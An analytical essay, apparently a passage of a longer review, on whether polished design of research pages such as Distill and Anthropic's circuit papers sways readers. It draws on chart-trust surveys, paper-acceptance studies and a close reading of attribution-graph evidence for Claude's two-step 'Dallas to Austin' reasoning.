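The MIT team interviewed 15 long-time users of the social media site Tumblr over video calls lasting 40 to 90 minutes. They chose Tumblr because Morgenstern had studied it for years and knew its users' tastes. Each person saw 8 to 15 charts from a set of 20. In some charts, the team replaced the titles, captions and legends with placeholder text in a matching typeface, so that interviewees could see the design but not the message.

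All 15 interviewees volunteered guesses about the charts' makers, including their age, job, politics and software. A lawyer attributed one chart to a man who didn't know how to use Excel and thought he was smarter than he was. The guesses were just as detailed when the text was unreadable. One person who had never read *The Economist* correctly named it as the source of a chart because of the formal style. The interviewer's questions may have encouraged some of this, but 13 of the 15 offered no guess for at least one chart, so they weren't simply inventing makers to be polite.

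Good design made some interviewees suspicious. One said that if a chart was so pretty that a graphic designer had clearly made it and a marketing team had approved it, "it's trying to sell you something". She thought a chart with "Microsoft Office vibes" was neutral and a bit more objective. Another saw good intentions in a naive chart because its maker seemed not to realize that data could be arranged to suit a story. But a plain or clumsy look didn't always help. One interviewee distrusted a chart whose maker seemed unbiased but incompetent.

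One interviewee thought a chart looked scientific because it contained so much data. An attribution graph with thousands of connections might also look scientific to readers who never trace any of them, although the experiment on visual complexity found no such effect overall.

These associations depend on the community a reader belongs to. The eight interviewees most at home on Tumblr agreed closely about two charts. They attributed a pale pink one decorated with leaves to a young woman on a site like Instagram, where they thought style mattered more than substance, and one with an American flag to an angry young man on Reddit. In a later survey, people from outside Tumblr described the same design features but didn't connect them with either site.

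Interpretability researchers presumably have their own associations with page design, but nobody seems to have asked them about it. A narrow column with margin notes may remind a longtime Distill reader of Chris Olah, and a newcomer of a technology company's product page.

Interviewees often couldn't say which part of a design had prompted a guess. One said a chart's purple and blue reminded her of a presentation on women's health, but she didn't know why. Others apologized for guessing at all. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that people learn at school to regard scientific data as objective, so they feel they are doing something wrong when they judge a chart by its maker. Scientists have presumably learned this more thoroughly than most people, and may be even less willing to admit that design affected their judgment.

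Arvind Satyanarayan, one of the interview study's four authors, had been an editor of Distill, which announced his appointment in August 2018. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018), he had become an editor that May, two months after the journal published a paper he had co-written, and he worked at Google Brain at the time. He may well be fond of elaborate design, but the study seems unlikely to be an attempt to promote it, because people in the study distrusted charts for being too polished.

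### Beauty and the maker's motives

The interviews, with fifteen people from one left-leaning website, suggested that people might distrust a chart polished enough to be an advertisement and trust a relatively ugly one because they took it for the work of scientists. A sample like this can show that such reactions exist but not how common they are. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (Fox, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2025) followed up with surveys of 78 Tumblr users, 240 American adults from Prolific and another 40 from Prolific.

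In the two larger surveys, people imagined scrolling through a social media feed and saw five charts with unreadable text. They rated how attractive each chart was and how trustworthy its maker seemed. They also judged whether the maker was skilled at data analysis, shared their values, and wanted to inform or to persuade.

Fox and colleagues combined the answers of these 318 people and looked at how well the other ratings predicted trust. Beauty alone accounted for 12% of the variance in trust, which is a measure of how much the ratings differed from one another. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. When the model also included the guesses about the maker's skill, values and intent, it accounted for 51%. (A caption in the paper describes the 51% as including differences between individual raters, but the text gives 59% for that.)

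People trusted makers more if their charts were attractive, which agrees with Lin and Thornton's result. They also had more trust in makers who seemed to be skilled, to share the rater's values or to want to inform. Perceived intent contributed 38% and beauty 13%. These add up to 51%, but skill and shared values also contributed, so the contributions must overlap.

Beauty mattered less when the maker seemed to want to inform. In simplified form, with everything measured from its average,

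trust = (b − c × inform) × beauty + other terms

With invented values of 0.2 for b and 0.1 for c, an extra unit of beauty adds 0.3 to trust if the maker seems keen to persuade (inform = −1), but only 0.1 if the maker seems keen to inform (inform = +1). Beauty helped most where people had a reason to be wary. The maker's perceived intent mattered less when people thought the maker shared their values.

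The jump from 12% to 51% overstates how much people reason about motives. Each person gave all the ratings for a chart in one sitting, so a halo effect may have raised them together. Persuasive intent is also closer in meaning to trust than beauty is, so a question about it would probably predict trust better in almost any survey. And some of beauty's influence may be hidden in the other ratings. If an attractive chart makes its maker seem skilled, part of that effect appears under skill in the model.

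The surveys also can't show whether an attractive chart makes its claim more believable, because participants couldn't read the text. They were judging someone they didn't know by the layout alone.

In the smallest survey, 40 people rated five charts with unreadable text and then rated them again with the original text. Many at first attributed a colourful heatmap to an educational or scientific source. When they learned that it was about spices and came from the website Allrecipes, many attributed it to an individual, often a woman. They now thought its maker was more of an amateur at data analysis, but they trusted the chart more. A chart with an American flag had looked right-wing, but people placed its maker much further to the left once they could read that it was about corruption in Donald Trump's first administration.

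Answers about politics, trust and shared values changed the most. People apparently revise their guesses readily when they get better information about a chart. However, everyone saw the unreadable version first, so some may have felt they were supposed to change their answers.

When a page looks like a laboratory's work, the effect of its design may therefore depend mainly on why readers think the laboratory made the page. If they think Anthropic wants to explain how Claude works, they already have a reason to trust the page, and the survey results suggest that beautiful figures would add little. Readers who think Anthropic wants to sell Claude start out more doubtful. The figures might reduce their doubt, as the average survey response suggests, or increase it, as they would for the interviewee who took polish for marketing.

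If an independent researcher copies the style, some readers could assume she is as competent as a laboratory, while others could suspect she has the same motives as a company.

But readers of the actual pages can see who made them. If the smallest survey is a guide, Anthropic's name should outweigh much of what the layout suggests. The design probably has more influence when someone shares a figure without its byline.

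### What a journal's form did for Distill

Distill's founders hoped that a journal would make interactive articles respectable. Kent Anderson, founder of the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, was not impressed. In June 2018 he counted seven papers, two commentaries and one visualization in Distill. Of their 26 authors, 21 worked for Google. He also wrote that 12 had been editors of the journal, but his breakdown shows that these were three people, each counted once for every article they had co-written: Olah six times, Shan Carter five times and Satyanarayan once.

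Carter and Olah had called Distill "an independent organization", but Anderson could find no record of one and noted that Google owned the journal's web address. In their information for prospective authors, Distill's editors also listed the journal's registration with the Library of Congress under scholarly recognition. Anderson replied that this meant only that Distill had a serial number, which thousands of journals and magazines get through a clerical process. He was tempted to write Distill off as a "corporate vanity journal". He advised the editors to separate it from Google and add an editorial board and a layer of management.

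Anderson objected to who owned the journal and who chose its papers, and he didn't discuss any article's argument or figures. The design evidently didn't win him over, but he would have had the same objections if the journal had published plain PDFs.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs also had house journals, and Anderson answered that those carried their companies' names. Another commenter, who was helping an author with a plagiarism complaint against a technology company's defunct journal, wanted companies to publish ordinary industry reports instead, because people expect something that looks like a journal to operate like one. Anthropic puts its name on the thread, so Anderson's complaint about hidden ownership wouldn't apply to it. But the thread's papers look like Distill articles and have no referees, so the second commenter's objection might.

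Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger, rejected Anderson's advice. He wrote that Distill was "already taken seriously" and that scholarly publications should adapt instead. He regarded The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, so its view didn't surprise him. He offered little evidence of his own, mentioning that a Distill article on interpretability had distracted him for a good fifteen minutes. This shows that the article held his attention, but not that he believed it. A blogger at TU Delft, a Dutch university, recommended Anderson's article for its "solid arguments".

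By 2021, Distill's editors no longer thought that publishing in a journal like theirs much affected how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. More liberal institutions seemed to take good articles seriously "regardless of their venue and style", while more conservative ones remained unmoved. If the editors were right, Downes was correct that some people took Distill seriously, but those people would have taken the same articles seriously on a personal website. Anderson's editorial board would have extended an approach that the editors thought had already failed.

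The editors had put years of unpaid work into the journal, so they had good reason to want to believe it had helped. That makes their negative verdict more credible, although exhausted volunteers may also find it easier to close a journal they think isn't working. They gave no data, and they couldn't see how a hiring committee would have treated the same article if it had been published elsewhere.

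The editors also assume, in their phrase "high-quality articles", that institutions can recognize quality separately from style. A committee member who considers an article excellent may be responding partly to its diagrams, and an editor who hears only the favourable verdict could not tell. In any case, the editors were writing about professional credit, which a committee can give without checking whether an article's claims are true.

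### Enjoying a page and believing it

People who praise these pages mostly praise the experience of reading them. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the Distill article of the same name "another gorgeous paper". In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), he was delighted that Anthropic had published its two new circuit papers as "glorious mobile friendly HTML pages" instead of PDFs, and he asked for more. But he described one of their findings, that Claude uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, only as "hinting at an intriguing level of generalization". He gave no sign that the format had made him more confident in the results.

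Emmanuel Ameisen told Latent Space that before he joined Anthropic's interpretability team, he had followed the field for its "fascinating, often beautiful papers". By "beautiful" he may have meant the ideas as much as the design. He said he also joined because understanding the models became more exciting as they improved.

A critic can enjoy well-designed papers and remain unconvinced by them. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay on the Alignment Forum, is probably the clearest example. Its author calls Distill's papers "always a great pleasure to read" but hesitates to bet on the approach. The author reacts similarly to feature visualization, asking "it's pretty but is this useful?", but admits this reaction is a feeling and not a real argument.

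The arguments that follow have little to do with appearance. One is that a feature is not good or bad in itself. A model with a feature for guns may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognize a dangerous gun, so a complete list of its features wouldn't show whether it was safe. Someone could accept this objection to the research's usefulness for AI safety and still believe every result that Distill published.

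Complicated figures seem to have made the same author more doubtful. The essay reproduces a diagram from an analysis of a two-layer model and calls it "quite terrifying". The author reasons that if explaining such a small model takes a diagram like that, reverse engineering a large one looks very hard. The interviewee who thought a chart with a lot of data looked scientific had reacted to density in nearly the opposite way. They may have differed because the essay's author knew what the diagram was supposed to achieve.

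Other critics think the appeal of the pictures weakens them as evidence. *Feature Visualization*, an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems on the method that Distill made popular, points out that researchers keep the changes to the method that make its images easier for people to understand.

If researchers choose a visualization method because it produces intelligible images, those images can't confirm that networks learn features people can understand. One essay's author compares this to psychologists trying different analyses of their data until one gives a significant result, and suggests that researchers specify their procedure before testing a hypothesis. The author doesn't accuse anyone of deception and still values the images for exploring what a network does. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 workshop paper, similarly advises researchers to turn the intuitions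 they get from visualization into hypotheses that an experiment could refute, because visualization can help people think but "looks are often deceiving".

This objection is a good reason to be careful with the images, but it concerns how the researchers made them and would apply equally if they appeared in a plain PDF.

None of these people says that the style itself made them believe or reject a result, and researchers seem to say so rarely in public. Even if one did, the statement would be hard to interpret. A researcher who believes a paper on the Transformer Circuits thread may sincerely credit its experiments, but she saw them on the same page as the figures and the authors' names. If she is like the interviewee who couldn't explain why purple and blue suggested women's health, she may not know how much each of these influenced her.

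Even a reader who has followed both venues from the start might not be able to separate their style from Olah's reputation. He has written for both, so she has rarely seen one without the other.

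## Publication records: do better-looking papers fare better?

People may not know what made them believe a paper, but conferences record which papers they accept, and databases count citations. Researchers can therefore check, across thousands of papers, whether the better-looking ones were accepted or cited more often. The studies cover ordinary papers and preprints, mostly from machine learning and neighbouring fields, but not interactive pages.

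### Judging a paper by its thumbnail

This research began with *Paper Gestalt*, a joke paper written in 2010 under the obvious pseudonym von Bearnensquash. It proposed to reduce the workload of reviewers at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, by rejecting papers based on their looks. The experiment appears to be real, however. It used 1,196 papers from the main programs of three conferences as examples of good papers, and 665 papers from workshops (smaller meetings held alongside the conferences) as examples of bad ones.

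A program shrank each paper to a small picture of all its pages and measured colours, edges and textures. A learning method called AdaBoost then combined many crude rules into a weighted vote:

h(x) = α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … 

Each h on the right is 1 if one measurement exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and each α is the weight of that h. Raising the passing score rejects more bad papers, but also more good ones. At one setting, the program rejected more than half of the workshop papers and 15% of the conference papers. The paper includes Maxwell's equations "purely for aesthetic purpose", and the program gave it an 88.4% chance of being good.

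Huang (2018), in *Deep Paper Gestalt*, repeated the exercise with a neural network, using 5,618 conference papers and 1,503 workshop papers. He arranged the first eight pages of each paper in a single 224-by-224-pixel image. Each page had about 6,300 pixels, far too few for the text to be legible. After training on papers from 2013 to 2017, the network classified 92% of the 2018 papers correctly.

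The network's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 978 of the 1,225 papers in the test came from the main conference. A program that called every paper good would have been right 80% of the time. The error rates are more informative. The network could reject half of the workshop papers while also rejecting 0.4% of the conference papers, or three quarters of the workshop papers while also rejecting 5% of the conference papers.

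Huang then looked at which parts of the page had led the network to reject a paper. Rejections were often due to a partly empty last page or the lack of an illustration at the top of the first page. The network gave his own paper a 97.4% chance of being bad, which he attributed mainly to its incomplete pages.

None of this shows that looks swayed any reviewers. Some authors submitted only to a workshop, so the conference's reviewers may never have seen their papers. Huang also used the published versions, and authors have good reason to improve their figures once a major conference accepts their paper, so some of the polish may be a result of acceptance. Even a reviewer who ignored appearance might prefer papers with more experiments, which fill more pages and need more tables.

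A network can also find shortcuts unrelated to quality. When Huang left in the header that the publisher had added to the first page, his network scored 100%.

### A test with real rejections

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, had better data, from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its rejected submissions. They took 25,000 submissions, half accepted and half rejected, and removed the authors' names and other clues to the outcome. They trained one model on images of the pages and another on the extracted text, without the figures.

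On recent papers, the image model predicted 68.3% of decisions correctly and the text model 66.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The decisions are partly luck. When two committees at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed about roughly 23% of them. Konan and colleagues estimate from this that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 80% of the time on their balanced set.

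The image model's advantage of 2.3 percentage points is small, and visual polish can't explain all of it. The page images include plotted results, which are evidence that the text model didn't have. A much simpler model, which used counts such as the number of references, reached 61.1%, and paper length had the most weight in it.

Konan and colleagues also squeezed ten pages into a single image. The share of the text that a model could read fell from about 80% to 30%, but prediction accuracy fell only to 66.1%. This suggests that a paper's overall look helps predict how it fares. They call this a conjecture because they could not separate the look from the words that remained readable.

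The image model did little better than chance on papers with middling reviewer ratings, which also counts against the idea that appearance decides close cases. If reviewers or chairs had used appearance to break ties, the model should have done better on these papers. Appearance could still have influenced the ratings themselves. The models also saw papers that authors had revised in response to reviews, so again authors may have added some of the polish after the reviewers formed their opinions.

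A model trained on ICLR papers did worse on papers from a wider range of conferences (64.2%), and one trained on the wider range did worse on ICLR papers (60.7%). Konan and colleagues had to infer rejections for the wider set from a paper's absence from the proceedings, which may explain part of the drop. But these models seem unlikely to have learned a look common to all good research, and even less likely to work on pages from the Transformer Circuits thread.

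### Figures, tables and reviewers' scores

Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. For some years, reviewers had scored papers separately for technical novelty (new ideas), empirical novelty (new results) or overall contribution. Jung and colleagues counted the tables, figures and equations in about 15,000 papers from these years and compared the counts with the scores. These are the correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

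| Number of | Technical novelty | Empirical novelty | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Figures | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Equations | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Values between −0.02 and 0.02 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the others are tiny. The largest, 0.10, means the number of tables accounts for about 1% of the variation in reviewers' rankings of empirical novelty. Tables usually contain results, so reviewers who were asked about new results had a good reason to favor papers with more tables. Papers with more figures did not get better scores for contribution, which is evidence against the idea that figures sway reviewers.

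A correlation of about 0.1 can still matter to an author. In the same dataset, ICLR accepted 44% of papers that came with code, data or supplementary material and 33% of those that didn't, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.12. Jung and colleagues call this material a "decisive trust signal", but authors who have their code ready to share may simply have had their research in better shape when they submitted it.

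The number of figures is also a poor measure of design, because a paper with ten ugly plots scores higher than one with a single diagram as good as Gabriel Goh's.

### Diagrams and citations

Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Number and quality of diagrams in scholarly publications*, came closer to measuring quality. They studied the 195 long papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and counted citations three years later. Among papers with one or two diagrams, those that included a diagram of a whole system averaged 26.4 citations, compared with 7.4 for the rest.

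Papers with a system diagram may have more than three times as many citations because of the system rather than the diagram. Authors draw these diagrams when they have built a system, and other researchers can use and cite a new system. Additional diagrams didn't seem to help, since each one was associated with 5.6 fewer citations.

Marshall and colleagues also graded 119 diagrams of neural networks against 12 guidelines, such as whether a reader could understand the diagram without the main text. Papers whose diagrams met at least ten guidelines tended to have more citations. But only two guidelines were individually significantly related to citations, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce two or more such results about 12% of the time. Among the 30 most-cited papers, 8 used colour purely for decoration, compared with 12 of the 30 least-cited. This small difference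 doesn't support the idea that decoration attracts citations.

They also cite Lee and colleagues, who found that medical papers with more impact had a higher density of diagrams and plots. This seems to contradict their own result for additional diagrams, but they left out figures that report results, while Lee and colleagues included plots. Perhaps papers with more results get more citations, however they explain their methods.

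Lin and Thornton, whose participants trusted beautiful graphs more, also looked at the popularity of papers, which presumably means citations. In a January 2022 post, reproduced in datascience4psych's course notes *Exploratory Data Analysis*, Lin announced that beautiful visualizations "bias the popularity of scientific papers". The post gives no effect size, and "bias" is too strong a word for a correlation among existing papers, because a famous laboratory may both attract citations and employ people who make beautiful graphs.

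Citations are a noisy measure of merit. Konan and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.25 between reviewers' ratings of 2025 ICLR papers and the papers' later citations. Their model's scores correlated with citations about as strongly, though they consider this result preliminary.

### Careful authors and rich laboratories

Careful authors may do better research and also make better figures. This alone could produce correlations like those that Jung and colleagues found. Suppose that carefulness has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of figures and 0.5 with the quality of research, and that the quality of research has a correlation of 0.4 with reviewers' scores. If nothing else connects them, the correlation between figures and scores is

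0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

This equals the largest value in the table above, although the reviewers in this example pay no attention to the figures.

Money can have the same effect, because a rich group can afford both the computing time for more experiments and the staff to illustrate them. A rich group is also more likely to be famous, which is a bigger problem for studies of citations than for studies of ICLR, where reviewers don't officially know who wrote a paper. Researchers can adjust for a group's size or past citations, but no database records how careful its members are.

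These hidden causes could also make the influence of design look smaller than it is. If authors with weak results put extra work into their figures, polished papers would be worse on average. Reviewers could then give these papers undeserved credit even if the records showed no correlation.

Comparing papers by the same team reduces the problem, since a team's budget and habits change little from one paper to the next. But a team may save its best figures for its best results. It would be better to assign designers to papers by lottery. A journal could do this if its editors had far less time for coaching than authors could have used, as Distill's did. On average, the winners' research would be as good as the losers', so if the winners' papers earned more citations, the design help would be the likely cause.

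A conference could also repeat the NeurIPS experiment, with one committee reading a polished version of each paper and the other a plain version with the same data. If the committees disagree about 23% of papers, the number of papers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in acceptance is roughly

7.84 × 0.23 / 0.05² ≈ 720

where 7.84 is a constant that follows from the 80% and the usual threshold for significance. A large conference receives many times that number.

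To learn whether reviewers are wrong to be swayed by polish, researchers would also have to repeat the papers' experiments and check whether the polished papers' results held up more often.

### When polish becomes cheap

*Paper Gestalt* predicted a "cat and mouse game" in which people with bad papers add equations and colourful figures to get past the program. Authors may already be copying one another's styling for more innocent reasons. *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,470 papers on data visualization from 2019 to 2024. It looked for small visual elements within the text, such as coloured labels, icons and word-sized charts, excluding any provided by the conference templates.

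Hong and colleagues found such embellishments in 374 papers, or 25%, with an average of about 32 in each. The share was about 18% in 2019 and rose over the period. The most common purpose was to point readers to part of a figure or to another passage, much as labels do in a Distill article. Hong and colleagues suggest that better editing tools may have contributed to the increase, but they don't yet know how embellishments affect readers. Visualization researchers are unusually interested in design, so other fields may be slower to adopt them.

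The best evidence of what happens when polish becomes easy to produce is about prose. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied preprints on three large online archives, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. To identify authors who had used a language model, they compared the words in each abstract with those in pre-ChatGPT abstracts and in versions that a model had rewritten.

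They did not measure polish directly. Instead they measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch reading ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. One with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21, so Kusumegi and colleagues would count it as more complex. They roughly measured a manuscript's quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

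More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for manuscripts written since 2023 without a language model, but with a lower chance for those written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal, as did other features of the writing, including promotional language. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex prose used to be an imperfect sign of merit and that language models are destroying its value as a signal.

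They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. Their method almost certainly misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, so the manuscripts it detects probably include a disproportionate share of careless ones. Among these, the most complex may be the ones their authors edited least. The reversal could then be due as much to careless authors as to how easily models produce complex prose.

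Before ChatGPT, harder-to-read papers in Jung and colleagues' ICLR data were, if anything, slightly less likely to be accepted. In 2024 and 2025 they were somewhat more likely to be accepted, though papers with shorter sentences also did better. The study didn't separate papers by whether their authors had used a language model, so the later result is compatible with the reversal. But the earlier result makes it doubtful that complex writing was ever a dependable sign of quality at this conference.

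Kusumegi and colleagues write that complex machine-written language often "disguises weak scientific contributions". But they judge weakness by the decisions of reviewers and editors, who evidently rejected many of these manuscripts, so the language didn't hide the weakness very well from people who had to read the whole paper.

Their data end in mid-2024, and writing with language models has spread since. A study from August 2026 is titled *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Once nearly everyone uses a language model, researchers will struggle to find comparable authors who don't.

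### From prose to interactive figures

AI coding tools are now making custom figures easier to make too, but the results for prose don't apply to them. Those results are about long words and sentences, and a good Distill article might score low for complexity because Distill's editors wanted explanations that were easy to follow. The results therefore don't show whether such articles have lost their value as a signal.

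Unlike fluent prose alone, an interactive figure can also contain evidence. A language model can write an equally fluent defense of a right or wrong label for a feature, but a wrong label won't fit the texts in a complete feature browser, however easy the browser was to code.

The effect of polish also depends on who is reading. Preprints with complex machine-written prose did badly in peer review, where the reviewers' job was to look past the writing. Pages on a laboratory's own website don't have to pass peer review.

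Kusumegi and colleagues expect that as writing becomes less informative, editors and reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. If readers of interpretability research react the same way, making polished design easier to produce could increase the advantage of a laboratory like Anthropic. An independent researcher could match the look of its pages, but readers who no longer took that look as a sign of quality would have more reason to consider who published the work.

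## Case studies: what the polished pages let a reader check

A reader who trusts neither a page's design nor the name at the top can test some of its claims with what the page provides and others with an open model and a few days' work. She has to take the rest on trust.

One example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains claims of all these kinds. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorized it from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues claim that the model takes the two steps internally, and that a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside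 them.

### How an attribution graph is made

The method comes from the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and processing layers, which work on the information at each word. The researchers trained a replacement for the processing layers and kept the attention exactly as it was when the real model read the sentence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version of the replacement had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time.

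The stand-in never reproduces the real model's activity perfectly, so the researchers add the missing part back as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. With these corrections, the stand-in's output exactly matches Claude's for that one sentence.

Fixing the attention makes the remaining arithmetic simple. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. If, to use invented numbers, a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

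Even a short sentence can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the less important ones. It converts the inputs of each node into shares that add up to 1, then sums the influence along every path to the answer. Suppose "say Austin" features supply 60% of the input to the answer, and Texas features supply the other 40% as well as half of the input to "say Austin". The total influence of the Texas features is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. By default, the program keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence.

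Making a graph easier to read also makes it less complete. *Circuit Tracing* gives figures for four settings of the program on a prompt about an acronym. The completeness score measures the share of input to the important nodes that the remaining features account for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
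| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 27 lowers completeness by a third.

Fifty-five nodes are still too many for a clear diagram, so the researchers label the features and group them into supernodes by hand. In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". One of the Texas features responds to text about the state's laws and government, but the label leaves out laws and government because only the link to Texas matters for this question.

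Grouping features seems a reasonable simplification, but *Circuit Tracing* gives no score for the groups, so readers must decide for themselves whether they make sense. The researchers also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the finished diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit parts they consider necessary but boring. They tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none good enough, though that may be changing, judging by the title of *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026).

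### What the interactive graph reveals

From the Dallas diagram, readers can open the interactive graph it summarizes and click on a node to see what feeds into it, what it feeds into and which texts activate it. A reader who doubts that the "Texas" group is about Texas can look at each of its features. She can also find features that the diagram leaves out, such as one that is active when "Austin" is the likely next word but makes the model less likely to say it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

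This kind of checking takes skill and time. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can see the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and can usually get the overall picture within one or two hours. They also warn that the interface takes time to learn, and say that readers can follow the paper without it. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post, describes several days spent on a graph of the same Dallas sentence, printing out activations and annotating them by hand. That work included developing a new method, so the times aren't directly comparable, but most readers of a long article won't spend even two hours on one of its figures.

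The interactive graph also shows only a selection of nodes. For this paper, the researchers pruned the graphs further than usual to make them easier to explore, and tagged some key nodes beforehand so that the program would keep them. A reader who finds the "Texas" features in the graph can't tell whether those features would have survived pruning without a tag. The researchers also merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token, which makes the graph tidier but hides which layers the errors come from.

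### Experiments on the real model

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers still had to show that Claude works the same way. To do this, they set the activity of one group of features in Claude to a negative multiple of its usual value and recorded what changed.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude continue with a word that wasn't a capital. The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original sentence and activated those California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

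This last result is strong evidence. If Claude had only memorized that a sentence about Dallas ends in "Austin", replacing an intermediate idea of Texas should not have produced the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues had also fixed their labels and groups before running the tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

The charts of how one group of features affects another are less convincing because Lindsey and colleagues apply each change over a range of layers, and within that range the effects on other features agree with the graph by construction. They acknowledge this and consider the model's output the most important check.

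*Circuit Tracing* adds that the researchers typically tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect. This selection exaggerates effects. If ten settings had independent random effects with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 1.5. But Sacramento is very unlikely to have come up by chance, so the selection is a better reason to doubt the size of an effect than to doubt the Dallas result.

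Readers can't repeat any of these experiments, because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights. They can explore the graph, but it is only a hypothesis about Claude, and they have to trust the researchers' report of the experiments that support it. The graph is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments, and someone who spends an hour exploring it may become more confident in the two-step claim without having checked the experiments behind that claim.

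Outsiders can at least try the method on other models. Anthropic has used its released tools to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have collaborated on replications and extensions, published on Neuronpedia. Such work can show whether the method is useful in general, but it can't confirm that Claude 3.5 Haiku used its Texas features to reach the answer "Austin".

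### The other three quarters

How the researchers chose their examples matters as much as how they tested them. Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They call the published cases successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They also say they tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing the cases, so they are less likely to have picked cases because the experiments worked.

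Reporting a failure rate of three in four is unusually frank, and few researchers would invent such a figure. But it is hard to use, because Lindsey and colleagues don't define "satisfying" and describe the share of satisfying results as difficult to quantify. If they mostly tried prompts they expected to work, the success rate for ordinary text would be lower.

A less prominent qualification concerns the paper's best-known result, that Claude plans the rhyme at the end of a line of verse before writing the line. In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues add that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either Claude doesn't always plan or the stand-in lacks the right features. This doesn't contradict the finding, because they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. But a reader who remembers only that Claude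 plans its rhymes believes more than the paper supports.

The graphs also leave out some of the computation, even when they look complete. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. In the graph for a deliberately garbled request, almost all the nodes were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

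The stand-in is also a rough copy of the model. Without corrections, the largest stand-in for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, though the researchers had excluded the easiest tokens. A corrected stand-in matches the original on the sentence under study but can still respond differently when someone changes a feature. The researchers found the two models' responses fairly similar one layer after the change but much less similar many layers later.

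Lindsey and colleagues sensibly conclude that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed a problem.

### All the features, some of them or the best of them

The main defence against cherry-picked examples is to let readers look at features the researchers didn't pick. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) was an early example. It studied a network so small that the researchers could put all of the about 4,000 features from their main example in a browser. Readers who suspected the features discussed in the text were unusually clear could open others and compare.

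With 30 million features nobody can look at them all, but a random sample works nearly as well. *Circuit Tracing* shows 50 randomly sampled features from several layers of each of its two models. Treating these as a simple random sample, if a share p of all the features makes no sense, the chance that none of those appears among the 50 is

(1 − p)^50

If one feature in ten makes no sense, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is about 0.5%, so a reader will almost certainly see one. If one in a hundred makes no sense, that chance is about 61%, so the reader probably won't see any, although there would be 300,000 of them. A sample of this size can reveal common problems but may miss rare ones.

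A hand-picked gallery gives no such assurance. If only one feature in 100,000 made sense, there would still be 300 good ones, enough to fill six galleries of 50. The features in the Dallas graph fall in between. The researchers chose the sentence, but they didn't choose the features one by one for clarity, since a feature had to be active on that sentence and influence the answer.

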